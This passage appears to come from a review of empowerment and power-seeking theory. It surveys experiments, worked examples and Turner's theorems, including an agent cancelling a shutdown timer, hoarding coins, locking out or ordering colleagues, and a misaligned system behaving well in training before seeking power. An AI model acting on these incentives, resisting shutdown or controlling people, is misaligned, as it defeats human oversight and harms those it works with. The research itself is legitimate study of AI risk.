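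In the third experiment, lava spread from one corner every five turns. No agent died in about 50 runs. Most built a small island above the lava, sometimes only one block, and stayed there. Others dug a cave and sealed the roof, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a simple penalty for touching lava would also have kept an agent alive. They were more interested that a single rule, which doesn't mention lava, also led agents to dig tunnels and build bridges.

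These worlds had only 72, 150 and 168 positions, and each contained a single agent, so the experiments could show self-preservation and construction but not interference with other agents. Which structures were worth building also depended on the agent's position sensor. Salge and colleagues suggest that an agent able to sense the blocks around it might have reason to build various other structures.

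Mohamed and Rezende tested their estimate of empowerment in similar small worlds. In one with a key and a closed door, empowerment was highest near the key until the agent collected it, and then highest near the door. In another, the agent placed bricks to hold back flowing lava. These agents also changed their surroundings, and collecting the key is a simple case of acquiring something useful. But because there was only one key, the experiment could not test whether the agent would have gathered more than it needed.

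### Food and stored energy

An experiment can test whether an agent builds up reserves only if the agent has something to store. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) compared empowerment with a motive they proposed, using a world where the agent can store energy. The world has four connected rooms, 104 cells in all, with food in one corner of each room. The agent uses one unit of energy per step and dies if it runs out. Eating refills its reserve, which holds at most 100 units.

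The empowerment agent sensed its position and energy, looked five steps ahead and followed the greedy rule. It started with 30 units of energy in the middle of a room. It then alternated between the middle of the room, where it could reach many different cells, and the food source, which it visited when its energy was low. It kept to a small part of the arena.

The agent replenished its energy store, but only when the store was running low. Its empowerment depended on how many cells it could reach in five steps, and a shortage of energy reduces that number only if the energy could run out within those steps. A larger reserve would not let the agent reach any more cells in that time, so five-step empowerment gives it no reason to build one up. The cap of 100 units would also have limited any hoarding, and there was no competitor for the food.

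The rival agent maximises what Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call the occupancy of future paths. In this experiment, that means the total entropy of its future actions:

V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ H(A | sₜ)

where the sum runs over all future steps and the discount factor γ was 0.99. The agent gains by varying its actions for as long as possible, so it has to stay alive and tends to prefer places where it has many actions to choose from. It built up enough energy to travel far and, over time, visited all four rooms. It therefore made more use of its energy reserve than the empowerment agent did, although the formula does not mention control over outcomes.

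A second comparison used a pole balanced on a moving cart. The empowerment agent looked three actions ahead and held each action for ten time steps. It kept the pole close to upright, while the path-occupying agent constantly swung it from side to side. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that maximising empowerment tends to produce predictable behaviour with little variety.

The observations support that conclusion for agents that follow the greedy rule over a short horizon. But the agents differed in how far ahead they planned as well as in what they maximised. In the four rooms, a discount factor of 0.99 gives substantial weight to roughly the next hundred steps, whereas the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead. An agent that learned to collect empowerment over a long period might also have travelled more widely and kept a larger reserve.

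### Empowerment as an addition to a task reward

Leibfried and colleagues did add up empowerment over time, and combined it with an ordinary reward. In one version, the agent maximises

average of Σ γᵗ [α r + β log (p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s))]

Here r is the task reward, and α and β set the weight of each part. π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave the action the agent took, and p(a | s′, s) is the probability an observer would give that action after seeing the next state, s′. The fraction is large when the action was hard to predict beforehand but is easy to identify from the next state. Its logarithm, averaged over actions and next states, is the mutual information between them.

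Leibfried and colleagues combined task reward with empowerment. In a small grid world with the task reward switched off, their method gave high values to states with many places to go next and low values to corners and dead ends. They then tested the combined reward on simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. It improved early learning in some tasks, but neither version of the method consistently did better than the strongest existing method in the comparison. They did not find this surprising, because a task can reward an agent for being in a state with little empowerment. They measured task scores, which show whether empowerment helps a robot learn but provide little evidence about whether it makes a robot accumulate anything.

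Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, used grid worlds with doors and keys, where the agent saw only a seven-by-seven area, mostly in front of it. They trained two neural networks to predict the agent's next view, and gave only one of them the agent's action as input. The agent's extra reward was the difference between the two networks' errors, which is large when the action strongly affects what the agent sees next. This reward is closer to effective empowerment than to empowerment because it uses the actions the agent actually takes.

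An extra reward inspired by empowerment helped agents learn faster in some tasks but not all. In a world of three rooms, agents with this reward needed 670,000 steps on average to master the task, compared with 6.7 million for agents without it. Agents with a reward for novelty were faster still, at 330,000 steps. In a task with a key and a locked door, the empowerment-inspired reward made no significant difference. In a corridor task with a key, agents with this reward learned fastest.

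The agents in the last two tasks picked up keys and opened doors, but they could not earn the task reward any other way, so this is not evidence that empowerment leads agents to collect useful objects. These worlds contained no other agents to interfere with.

### Groups of empowerment-driven agents

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated several agents that each maximised their own empowerment. In their method, the actions of others count as noise, because they make it harder for an agent to determine what its own sensor will register. Each agent in these simulations sensed only its own angle, and in that case their approximation of empowerment reduces to

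E = ½ ln(1 + S/N)

The result is in nats. S is the variation in the angle that the agent's own actions can cause, and N is the variation from sensor noise and the other agents. An agent can therefore gain empowerment by increasing its own influence or by moving to a state where others influence it less. S and N depend on how every agent might act, so the method adjusts each agent's action probabilities in turn until no agent can gain by changing only its own. Each agent then moves towards higher empowerment, assuming that the others take no action during that step.

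In the first simulation, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent controlled the motor at its own hinge and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. Shah and colleagues varied the strength of the two motors. When one was much stronger, its pendulum tended to stand upright and hold the weaker one back through the tendon. When the two were similar in strength, both pendulums could stand up together. Each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum, though the dominant one also had a stronger motor. When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left pendulum could stand up with a weaker motor than before.

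Shah and colleagues describe these outcomes as dominance and cooperation. In the case they call dominance, one pendulum stood up and the tendon restricted the other. This is the most direct example in these experiments of one agent interfering with another by pursuing empowerment, but the reason for it is less clear. The stronger agent may have gained by reducing the other's influence on its angle, or it may have restricted the other merely because standing up pulled on the tendon. Repeating the simulation with the other agent's actions left out of N would help distinguish these explanations. The agents had nothing to store and nothing around them to alter except each other.

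The second simulation was a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed on a flat surface that wraps around at the edges. Each agent tends to turn towards the average heading of its neighbours, but it can also steer. Without the empowerment rule, the whole flock soon moved in one direction, and average empowerment fell steadily as it did. With the rule, average empowerment stayed much higher, and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues interpret this as resistance to losing individual freedom of direction. The agents influenced their neighbours but could not block or confine other agents, and again there was nothing to collect.

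Agents with different sensors have behaved very differently in groups. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with a 2019 model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which agents maximised the number of different views they could reach, a goal that overlaps with empowerment. Those agents saw their neighbours through a simple artificial eye and formed a single flock moving in one direction. Salge and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which agents sensed only how many others were nearby. Those agents gathered in clusters, because they could change their sensor readings only when others were near. The three models also differed in how the agents moved and chose their actions, so the sensors may not explain all of the difference in behaviour.

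## When resources, survival and control over others raise empowerment

The experiments gave agents little to stockpile and few ways to interfere with others, so they do not show how an empowerment maximiser would treat resources and other people. Small cases are easy to calculate by hand from the definition, and they can show which of Bostrom's convergent values such an agent would pursue. The numerical examples below are calculated this way and do not come from published studies. They use the original, endpoint version of empowerment and assume an agent that follows the greedy rule with an exact model of its world.

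### Coins and locked doors

An agent is in a long row of rooms with a locked door between each room and the next. Opening a door uses up one coin, and the door locks again behind the agent. At each step the agent can stay or advance, and it senses only which room it is in. It has k coins and a horizon of n steps.

After n steps, the agent could still be in its present room, or it could have advanced until it ran out of coins or time. It can therefore reach min(k, n) further rooms, where min(k, n) is the smaller of the two numbers. Every outcome is certain, so its empowerment is

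E = log₂(1 + min(k, n))

| Coins | Horizon of 3 steps | Horizon of 7 steps | Horizon of 31 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 7 | 2 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 31 | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits |

Each additional bit takes twice as many coins as the one before, so the first coin adds 1 bit and the seventh adds only 0.19. These diminishing returns make the agent cautious. Suppose an agent with three coins and a seven-step horizon can exchange them for a coin toss that pays either seven coins or none. The toss pays 3.5 coins on average, but the agent's average empowerment after it is only 1.5 bits. Keeping the three coins gives it 2 bits, so an agent that compares average empowerment declines the toss.

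An agent gains from additional coins only until it has one for each step it looks ahead. If it looks seven steps ahead, it accepts any coin it is offered until it has seven, and an eighth doesn't change its score. Until then, it gains just as much from a coin that belongs to someone else, because the formula doesn't take ownership into account.

The agent also hoards its coins. If it has three and spends one to advance, its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.58. It therefore stays in the first room indefinitely and never visits the rooms that give it its score. An agent with ten coins and a three-step horizon can spend seven without losing empowerment, but it keeps the last three. On Bostrom's argument, an agent with a goal would behave differently, because it collects resources in order to use them.

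The agent hoards its coins only because they buy nothing permanent. Suppose instead that each door stays open once the agent has paid, and that the agent can also walk back. With four coins and a two-step horizon, it can reach three rooms from the first room, four from the second and five from the third. It therefore spends two coins to reach the third room and stays there with the other two, which it needs to keep the next two rooms within reach. The climbing agent in the block world likewise used its blocks, because a staircase gives lasting access to higher levels.

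Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent could return to where it started. In the original one-way row, no other room would count, so coins would not raise the agent's sustainable empowerment and it would have no reason to hoard them.

### What removes the limit, and what removes the incentive

With a longer horizon, the agent accumulates more coins before it stops. Extending the horizon from 7 steps to 31 lets another 24 coins increase empowerment. The length of the row also limits accumulation, since extra coins add nothing once the agent can reach every room.

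Resources that add new actions can avoid the horizon limit. Suppose the agent is in a hall with many side doors, each with its own key. With m different keys it can stay or go through any of m doors, so its empowerment is log₂(1 + m) even at a horizon of one step. Each key adds less than the one before, but every new key adds something until the agent has one for each door. Money can work like the coins, when it pays for more of what the agent can already do, or like the keys, when it buys a tool that does something new.

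These effects all depend on the agent's sensor being able to distinguish the outcomes. If every room looks the same to the agent, its empowerment is zero bits however many coins it has, so it has no reason to collect them. A more detailed sensor can strengthen the incentive. Suppose the agent in the one-way row can also throw coins away and sense how many it has left. Three coins then allow ten combinations of room and remaining coins, which gives 3.32 bits instead of 2. Predicting what a maximiser will collect therefore requires knowing its horizon, its possible actions and its sensor.

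### Staying switched on

A permanently switched-off agent, like a dead one in the lava experiments, has 0 bits of empowerment, the lowest possible score. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore avoids such a state if it can foresee it and has an alternative that scores higher.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, treat this as a useful property. They want robots to behave in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, and they propose the robot's own empowerment as a stand-in for the third law, which requires a robot to protect its own existence. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argue that empowerment can give an agent with a precarious existence a value function of its own. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*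 (2025) makes the related point that an agent with more control over its future is more likely to be able to meet its future bodily needs.

Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, an empowerment maximiser protects itself even though it has no task to complete. Being switched off would reduce its empowerment to 0, but so would being shut in a cupboard where nothing it does changes its sensor reading, so it has no more reason to avoid one than the other. It will also risk destruction for a large enough gain in empowerment. For example, if it has 2 bits and can take an action that destroys it one time in four and otherwise leads to 3 bits, it will take the risk, because the average result is 2.25 bits.

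With a short horizon, the robot may not account for a shutdown until it is too late to prevent it. Suppose a timer will switch the robot off in 20 steps, after which its sensor will go blank, and only a button in another room can cancel the timer. With a five-step horizon, the shutdown does not affect the robot's calculations until it is five steps away. If the robot is then eight steps from the button, it cannot get there in time. With a ten-step horizon, it could still cancel the timer from the same distance, because positions too far away to reach the button in time would score zero.

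Although an agent with a longer horizon would foresee a permanent shutdown sooner, it may have less reason to resist a brief restart. Three steps without power reduce two-step empowerment to zero, but they still leave 17 working steps in a 20-step horizon.

The experiment with spreading lava offers some evidence that distant threats have little influence. Salge and colleagues report that the lava hardly affected the agents' choices at first because it cut off very few of the positions they could reach. The number of reachable positions began to fall around turn 10, and the differences between safe and dangerous actions grew as the lava came closer.

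### Other people as a source of noise

Other people can interfere with a robot's actions without switching it off. Suppose a robot has two buttons, one for a red lamp and one for a green lamp, and senses only which lamp is lit. If the buttons work reliably, it has 1 bit of empowerment. Now suppose a colleague at the same panel unpredictably swaps the result a quarter of the time. The robot's empowerment is then

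E = 1 − H(0.25) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

where H(0.25) is the entropy of an event with a probability of one quarter. If the robot locks the colleague out, it regains the full bit. The colleague may have been swapping the lamps to get the colour they wanted, in which case the robot's gain takes away their control.

The robot doesn't have to stop the colleague to have 1 bit. If the colleague swapped the result every time, the robot could press the opposite button and would still have 1 bit. The same would be true if it could see before each press whether the colleague was about to swap the result. The robot loses control because it can't predict the swaps. Locking the colleague out, learning their habits and asking what they plan to do can all restore the same amount of control, and the formula doesn't score the gentler methods higher.

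Published work supports treating other agents as noise. Salge and colleagues cite simulations in which unpredictable agents lowered the empowerment of an agent that interacted with them. Salge and Polani calculated a robot's empowerment at different positions around a person, with a safety system that switched the robot off whenever the two came close. Empowerment was zero within the shutdown distance and reduced just outside it. A robot guided only by empowerment would tend to keep away from the person, partly because of the safety system. Predicting the person's movements more accurately reduced the noise, which would let the robot stay closer on the side the person was moving away from.

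They also describe a computer-game companion that avoided the player's line of fire. Its model treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting it. When the designers changed the model to assume that the player would not kill the companion, it became less inclined to flee. Whether a maximiser avoids people can therefore depend on how it expects them to act, even if their behaviour does not change.

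### When cooperation pays

Other people can also add to an agent's options. If a colleague reliably opens whichever office door the delivery robot approaches, the robot has 3 bits of empowerment in the corridor without a keycard, instead of 1.58. This gives the robot a reason to stay near the colleague and keep them from harm, at least within its horizon. An unreliable helper adds less empowerment. If the robot could only choose whether to ask for one door, and the colleague responded half the time, it would have 0.32 bits, the same as at the sticky door.

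Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, report that groups of agents can start to coordinate spontaneously when each maximises its own empowerment, because shared information increases an individual's influence. In Salge and colleagues' summary of Capdepuy's work on agents that share an environment, one agent could gain empowerment only at another's expense in some settings. In others, selfish maximisation left the agents with high empowerment overall, or led their strategies to settle into a balance resembling a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone.

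A colleague who waits by the doors all day gives the robot the same 3 bits whether they volunteered or had no choice, so cooperation of this kind does not mean that the robot values the colleague's freedom. Shah and colleagues simulated a flock of 100 agents in which 99 maximised the empowerment of one leader. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the rest of the flock, while the others aligned with one another and gave up some of their own freedom of direction. The experimenters had given the 99 that objective, so the simulation does not show that a selfish agent would make others serve it.

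A selfish agent can have a direct incentive to control people if its sensor registers what they do. Suppose each of the delivery robot's actions combines a move to one of eight places with an order that sends a colleague to one of four rooms. If the colleague always obeys and the robot senses both locations, it can bring about 32 outcomes, so its empowerment is 5 bits instead of 3. If it senses only its own location, the orders add no empowerment. Control over the colleague raises empowerment in the same way as the keys, by letting the robot do new things, although Bostrom did not list control over other people as a separate convergent value.

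### Knowledge, technology and sensors

Bostrom's list also includes cognitive enhancement and better technology. Tools raise empowerment if they add actions or make results more reliable, so the argument about keys applies to them. The case for knowledge is weaker. An agent that learns how a switch is wired gains control it can rely on. But Salge and colleagues note that empowerment was not designed to encourage exploration, and that an agent with high empowerment has no reason to learn more about its surroundings. They also point out that an unexplored area can look noisy because the agent's model of it is poor. An agent maximising empowerment may then avoid the area, even if exploring it would increase its empowerment in the long run.

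Faster reasoning alone does not change open-loop empowerment, because the available actions and their outcomes stay the same. It could still help an agent find better states or calculate over a longer horizon. An agent following the greedy rule would pursue either improvement only if its model predicted a higher score from it.

Better sensors can raise empowerment without any change to the outside world. Klyubin and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to find the sensor layouts that gave an agent the most empowerment. They applied a small penalty for each sensor, so adding one was worthwhile only if it raised empowerment by more than the penalty. The best layout depended on where the agent started.

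An agent that could redesign its own sensors could give itself the maximum empowerment score, even in a bare cell, by adding a sensor that recorded its every action. With five actions and a ten-step horizon, that maximum is 23.2 bits. Coins, open doors and obedient colleagues could then raise its score only by giving it new actions. The agent would still have a reason to stay switched on, but much less reason to acquire anything.

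### Why keeping one's goals does not follow

The remaining item on Bostrom's list is keeping one's final goals. Empowerment gives an agent no reason to do so, because the formula contains actions, outcomes and a sensor but no goal. If an engineer changes the delivery robot's destination from office 3 to office 5, the robot can still reach the same eight places from the corridor, so its empowerment stays at 3 bits.

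The same applies to the robot's motive to maximise empowerment. Its empowerment score depends on what it could do, regardless of what it will do. An engineer could reprogram it to sit in the corridor forever without changing that score, so a robot following the greedy rule would have no reason to resist. It would have a reason to resist having its wheels disabled, because that would remove some of its options.

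By contrast, an agent that tries to accumulate empowerment over time, as in Leibfried and colleagues' method, could have a reason to prevent its own reprogramming. If it can foresee that the change would make it drive into a dead end and stay there, it would expect to collect less empowerment in total. High empowerment over time is a final goal for this agent, so Omohundro's argument for protecting goals applies to it as it does to the goal of playing chess.

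## Why agents with other goals may seek power

Agents that maximise empowerment seek control for its own sake. To find out when agents with other goals would also seek control, Turner and colleagues work out which actions are best under most possible rewards. They measure power through rewards, an approach they think suits Markov decision processes (MDPs) better than empowerment does.

### Power as an average over goals

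A reward function assigns a reward to every state. For a reward function R, let V*_R(s, γ) be the largest total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it acts optimally, with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. Turner and colleagues define the POWER of the state as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer influence. The discount weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. The analyst must also choose how likely each reward function is. In the simplest choice, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

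Suppose the agent is in a state it can never leave. It receives the same reward r at every later step, so its POWER is the average of r, which is 1/2. If it can instead either stay or move to a neighbouring state and settle there, it picks the state with the higher reward. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average, so its POWER is 2/3. With m such states to choose from, all within one step, the same calculation gives m/(m + 1), so each extra state adds less than the one before.

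A neighbouring state adds less to a state's POWER if the agent cannot stay there. If the agent has to return after every visit, it can collect a higher reward in the neighbouring state only every other step. With γ = 0.9, the original state's POWER is then about 0.59.

For a patient agent, reversible moves hardly change POWER. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. The delivery robot beside the spare keycard gains almost no POWER by taking the card, as long as it could hang it up again. It could gain much more if this is its last chance to take the card.

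### Counting permutations

A state's POWER depends on which reward functions the analyst considers likely. If the only possible goal is to sit in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. To get conclusions that don't depend on this choice, Turner and colleagues looked at what happens when the same rewards are reassigned to different states.

Suppose the delivery robot must take one of two one-way lifts. Lift A leads to a floor with several rooms, and lift B leads to a floor with an exact copy of that layout plus a few more rooms. For any reward function that makes floor A the better choice, swapping the reward of each room on floor A with that of its copy on floor B makes floor B the better choice. After the swap, floor B is worth at least what floor A was worth before, because the robot can do there whatever it would have done on floor A. Floor A is worth at most what floor B was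 worth before, because it has only the rewards from the copied rooms.

Each reward function that favours floor A therefore has its own partner that favours floor B. Among the permutations of a reward function, those that favour A cannot outnumber those that favour B, so B is at least as good as A under at least half of them. This holds for any reward function and any discount factor, provided the robot can reach each floor only by its own lift. Turner and colleagues prove a matching result for POWER, in which they permute a whole distribution of reward functions.

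"Most" in these theorems means at least half of the permutations, counted equally. Turner and colleagues note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and much of the later dispute is about this point.

### What follows for shutdown

Turner and colleagues consider an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run (γ = 1), and so cares where it ends up but not how it gets there. For at least half of the permutations of any reward function, staying forever in one particular state is no better than the best alternative. Permanent shutdown is one such state, and a switched-off robot can't leave it, so an agent that wants to end up elsewhere must avoid being shut down.

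In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who walks into a ghost stays on one "game over" screen forever, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

The same theorem applies to stopping in harmless places. A robot that can stop anywhere in a room tends not to stay forever at a given spot in the middle, though it may pass through. Most permutations disfavour shutdown because it is a single state with no exit, and the proof uses no other fact about being switched off.

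The proofs also require a finite number of states, an agent that observes the full state and follows an optimal policy, and options that match exactly after relabelling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that irregular randomness can prevent an exact match. They expect their main conclusions to hold more generally. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

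### When more POWER is a detour

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents will seek it. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

A very patient agent can enter a row of three rooms at room 1 or room 2. The doors between rooms are one-way, so at each step the agent can only stay where it is or move forward one room. From room 1 it can settle in any of the three rooms, so its POWER is 3/4 in the limit as γ approaches 1. From room 2 it can settle in only two, so its POWER is 2/3. But entering at room 1 is best only if room 1 has the highest reward, which happens in one draw out of three. Otherwise, the agent reaches its preferred room a step sooner by entering at room 2.

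POWER averages how well an agent could do across many goals, so an action can raise it by helping a few goals a lot while slightly delaying the rest. Predicting behaviour requires knowing how many goals favour the action, which POWER does not measure. The action with more POWER is also optimal for most goals at an irreversible fork where the branches lead to separate sets of final situations and one set contains a copy of the other.

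POWER can also include abilities that an agent can't use. Some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows. Suppose a state leads to three resting places, and reaching two of them requires, for each, one exact action out of an astronomical number. With uniform random rewards and a very patient agent, the state's POWER is 3/4, but the variant is only 1/2 for an agent that hasn't found those two actions.

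### Agents that do not act optimally

The counting argument does not require optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers any procedure that takes a list of parameters, such as the values of different outcomes, and returns a choice. The paper calls a procedure retargetable if swapping some of the parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

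Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, and the values 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to them, one each. If the procedure picks the most valuable outcome, it chooses the ghost in two of the six permutations and a fruit in the other four. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's turns any permutation that favours the ghost into one that favours a fruit. In general, if each of n swaps changes the choice from A to B, and no two swaps ever produce the same parameter setting, at least n times as many permutations lead to B as to A. Turner's (2022) dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which includes both papers, concludes that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows as more power is at stake.

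This condition covers a wide range of procedures. It even covers one that picks an outcome at random, because most outcomes require Pac-Man to survive. It excludes a procedure that always picks the ghost. The "tendency" in the paper's title is therefore a pattern across parameter settings, and an individual agent can fit it without any motive to gain power.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with many rooms. A player who leaves the first room can reach far more screens after 1,000 steps than one who stays, so a procedure that can bring about any reachable screen leaves the room under most settings. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never finds the exit and so can't be redirected in this way, though Go-Explore, which is much better at exploring, probably can. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more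 retargetable, because a useful method has to work for many tasks. On this account, weak agents fail to resist shutdown because they can't learn how.

Their analysis also shows that the counting argument predicts self-preservation only if the agent chooses by outcomes, with parameters that describe how it values them. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the parameters are values for the moves, at least four times as many permutations of the values favour another move as favour climbing down, so the player tends to die. If they are values for later outcomes, most permutations favour climbing down, so the player tends to survive.

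### Agents with goals learned in training

Training is meant to shape an AI system's goals, rather than leaving them to be drawn at random from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the result holds for goals consistent with training. They define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training. The agent might have learned to pursue the coin or to reach the end, and these goals lead to different behaviour only when the coin is somewhere else.

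The theorem concerns an agent that arrives in a new state and can either shut down or carry on. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but by carrying on it could repeatedly visit another state and collect that state's reward each time. If a training-compatible goal still favours shutdown, the shutdown reward must be higher than the other state's reward. Swapping the two rewards makes carrying on better, because the agent can then collect the higher reward repeatedly.

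If the agent can reach n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. As the agent becomes more patient, more states can meet the condition, and the share grows.

This extension brings training into the theory, but it requires strong assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They also assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient, and that there are finitely many states and actions. Finally, they assume that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training, so the rewards in the new situation can be swapped without affecting training. But learned goals may carry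 over to new situations in a more orderly way. Both goals in the CoinRun example do, because the coin and the end of the level keep their value wherever they are.

### From useful to pursued

Even if power would help an agent with most goals, the agent may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis into three claims of increasing strength:

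- Goal Realization: certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to establish the strongest claim, and Thorstad thinks the theorems do not, because they concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent can seek POWER to better benefit humanity or save the whales.

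Thorstad had already made this objection, along with several others, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Another is the "wise fool" problem. The argument requires agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but the theorems model them with simple reinforcement learning, which leaves little room for reasoning about why they should not overpower it.

*Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine the same gap. Being a billionaire would help its author, Gallow, achieve many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. Whether an agent pursues power depends on the drawbacks and risks of doing so and on its other options. A robot that only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first. Some people reply that these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that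 a drawback is whatever the agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires.

Gallow argues that an ideally rational agent, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. The preference for more choices later fits well with Turner and colleagues' results, but Gallow does not equate it with seeking power in any ordinary sense. Thorstad reports Gallow's further argument that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

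Philosophers also disagree about whether instrumental reasoning favours keeping one's present goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues, against Omohundro, Bostrom and Gallow, that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for something to "promote" a goal. Sharadin considers one account based on probability and another based on fit, and argues that both weaken Bostrom's alarming conclusions.

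### Whether permutations describe possible agents

Thorstad's deeper objection is to counting permutations of an agent's values at all. An agent acts on its own values, so facts about rearranged values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't show that Thorstad nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would greatly increase the number of criminal permutations without making Thorstad more likely to commit a crime.

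A second example concerns how the world is divided into states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough to contain a copy of all the agent's other options, the theorem implies that most permutations favour entering it. Defenders could accept this, but then the threat has an easy technical fix. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with that reply but notes that accepting it means no longer counting states, which the shutdown result depends on.

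The Dreamland example weakens any forecast that relies only on the number of states, but it does not affect Omohundro's informal argument, because Dreamland would be as bad for his chess robot as being unplugged.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated the objection about permutations. They present their result as what to expect of an arbitrary reward function when nothing else is known, and they acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions. They reply that it may be hard to find one that avoids bad power-seeking. Thorstad responds that the theorems don't establish this difficulty, so it needs a separate argument.

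One such argument is about mistakes in training. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in levels with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen, but notes that many examples involve very simple systems and that none comes close to a desire to disempower humanity. Language models, by contrast, understand a good deal about morality. When Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

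That answer is evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do. Turner likewise writes in the dissertation that a very capable AI might know exactly what people wanted and still not do it, because knowing what people want is different from having it as a goal. In a 2024 paper, Thorstad also separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and asks for an argument that the motivation would be missing.

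*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well during training as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high rewards, which would reinforce the goals that made it behave strategically. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more openly. If this is right, good behaviour in training doesn't reliably distinguish an agent with good goals from a misaligned one that is waiting for training to end. But the argument assumes the system already has misaligned goals and understands its situation, so it explains how such goals could survive training better than why they would arise.

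### Power that can be ranked and power that cannot

Tarsney defends part of the thesis without relying on the theorems' assumptions about rewards. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree and maximises its expected utility. Its position gives it access to a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes, and more power means access to a larger set. Tarsney assumes that the agent's utilities are random in the sense that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, and that almost all such agents care about something.

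How strongly such an agent favours the more powerful of two positions depends on what "larger" means:

| What the larger set of lotteries contains | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| All of the smaller set, and more | More likely to choose the larger set |
| All of the smaller set, with room to spare in every direction | Almost certain to choose the larger set |
| A relabelled copy of the smaller set, and more | At least as likely to choose the larger set |
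| A relabelled copy of the smaller set, with room to spare in every direction | More likely to choose the larger set |

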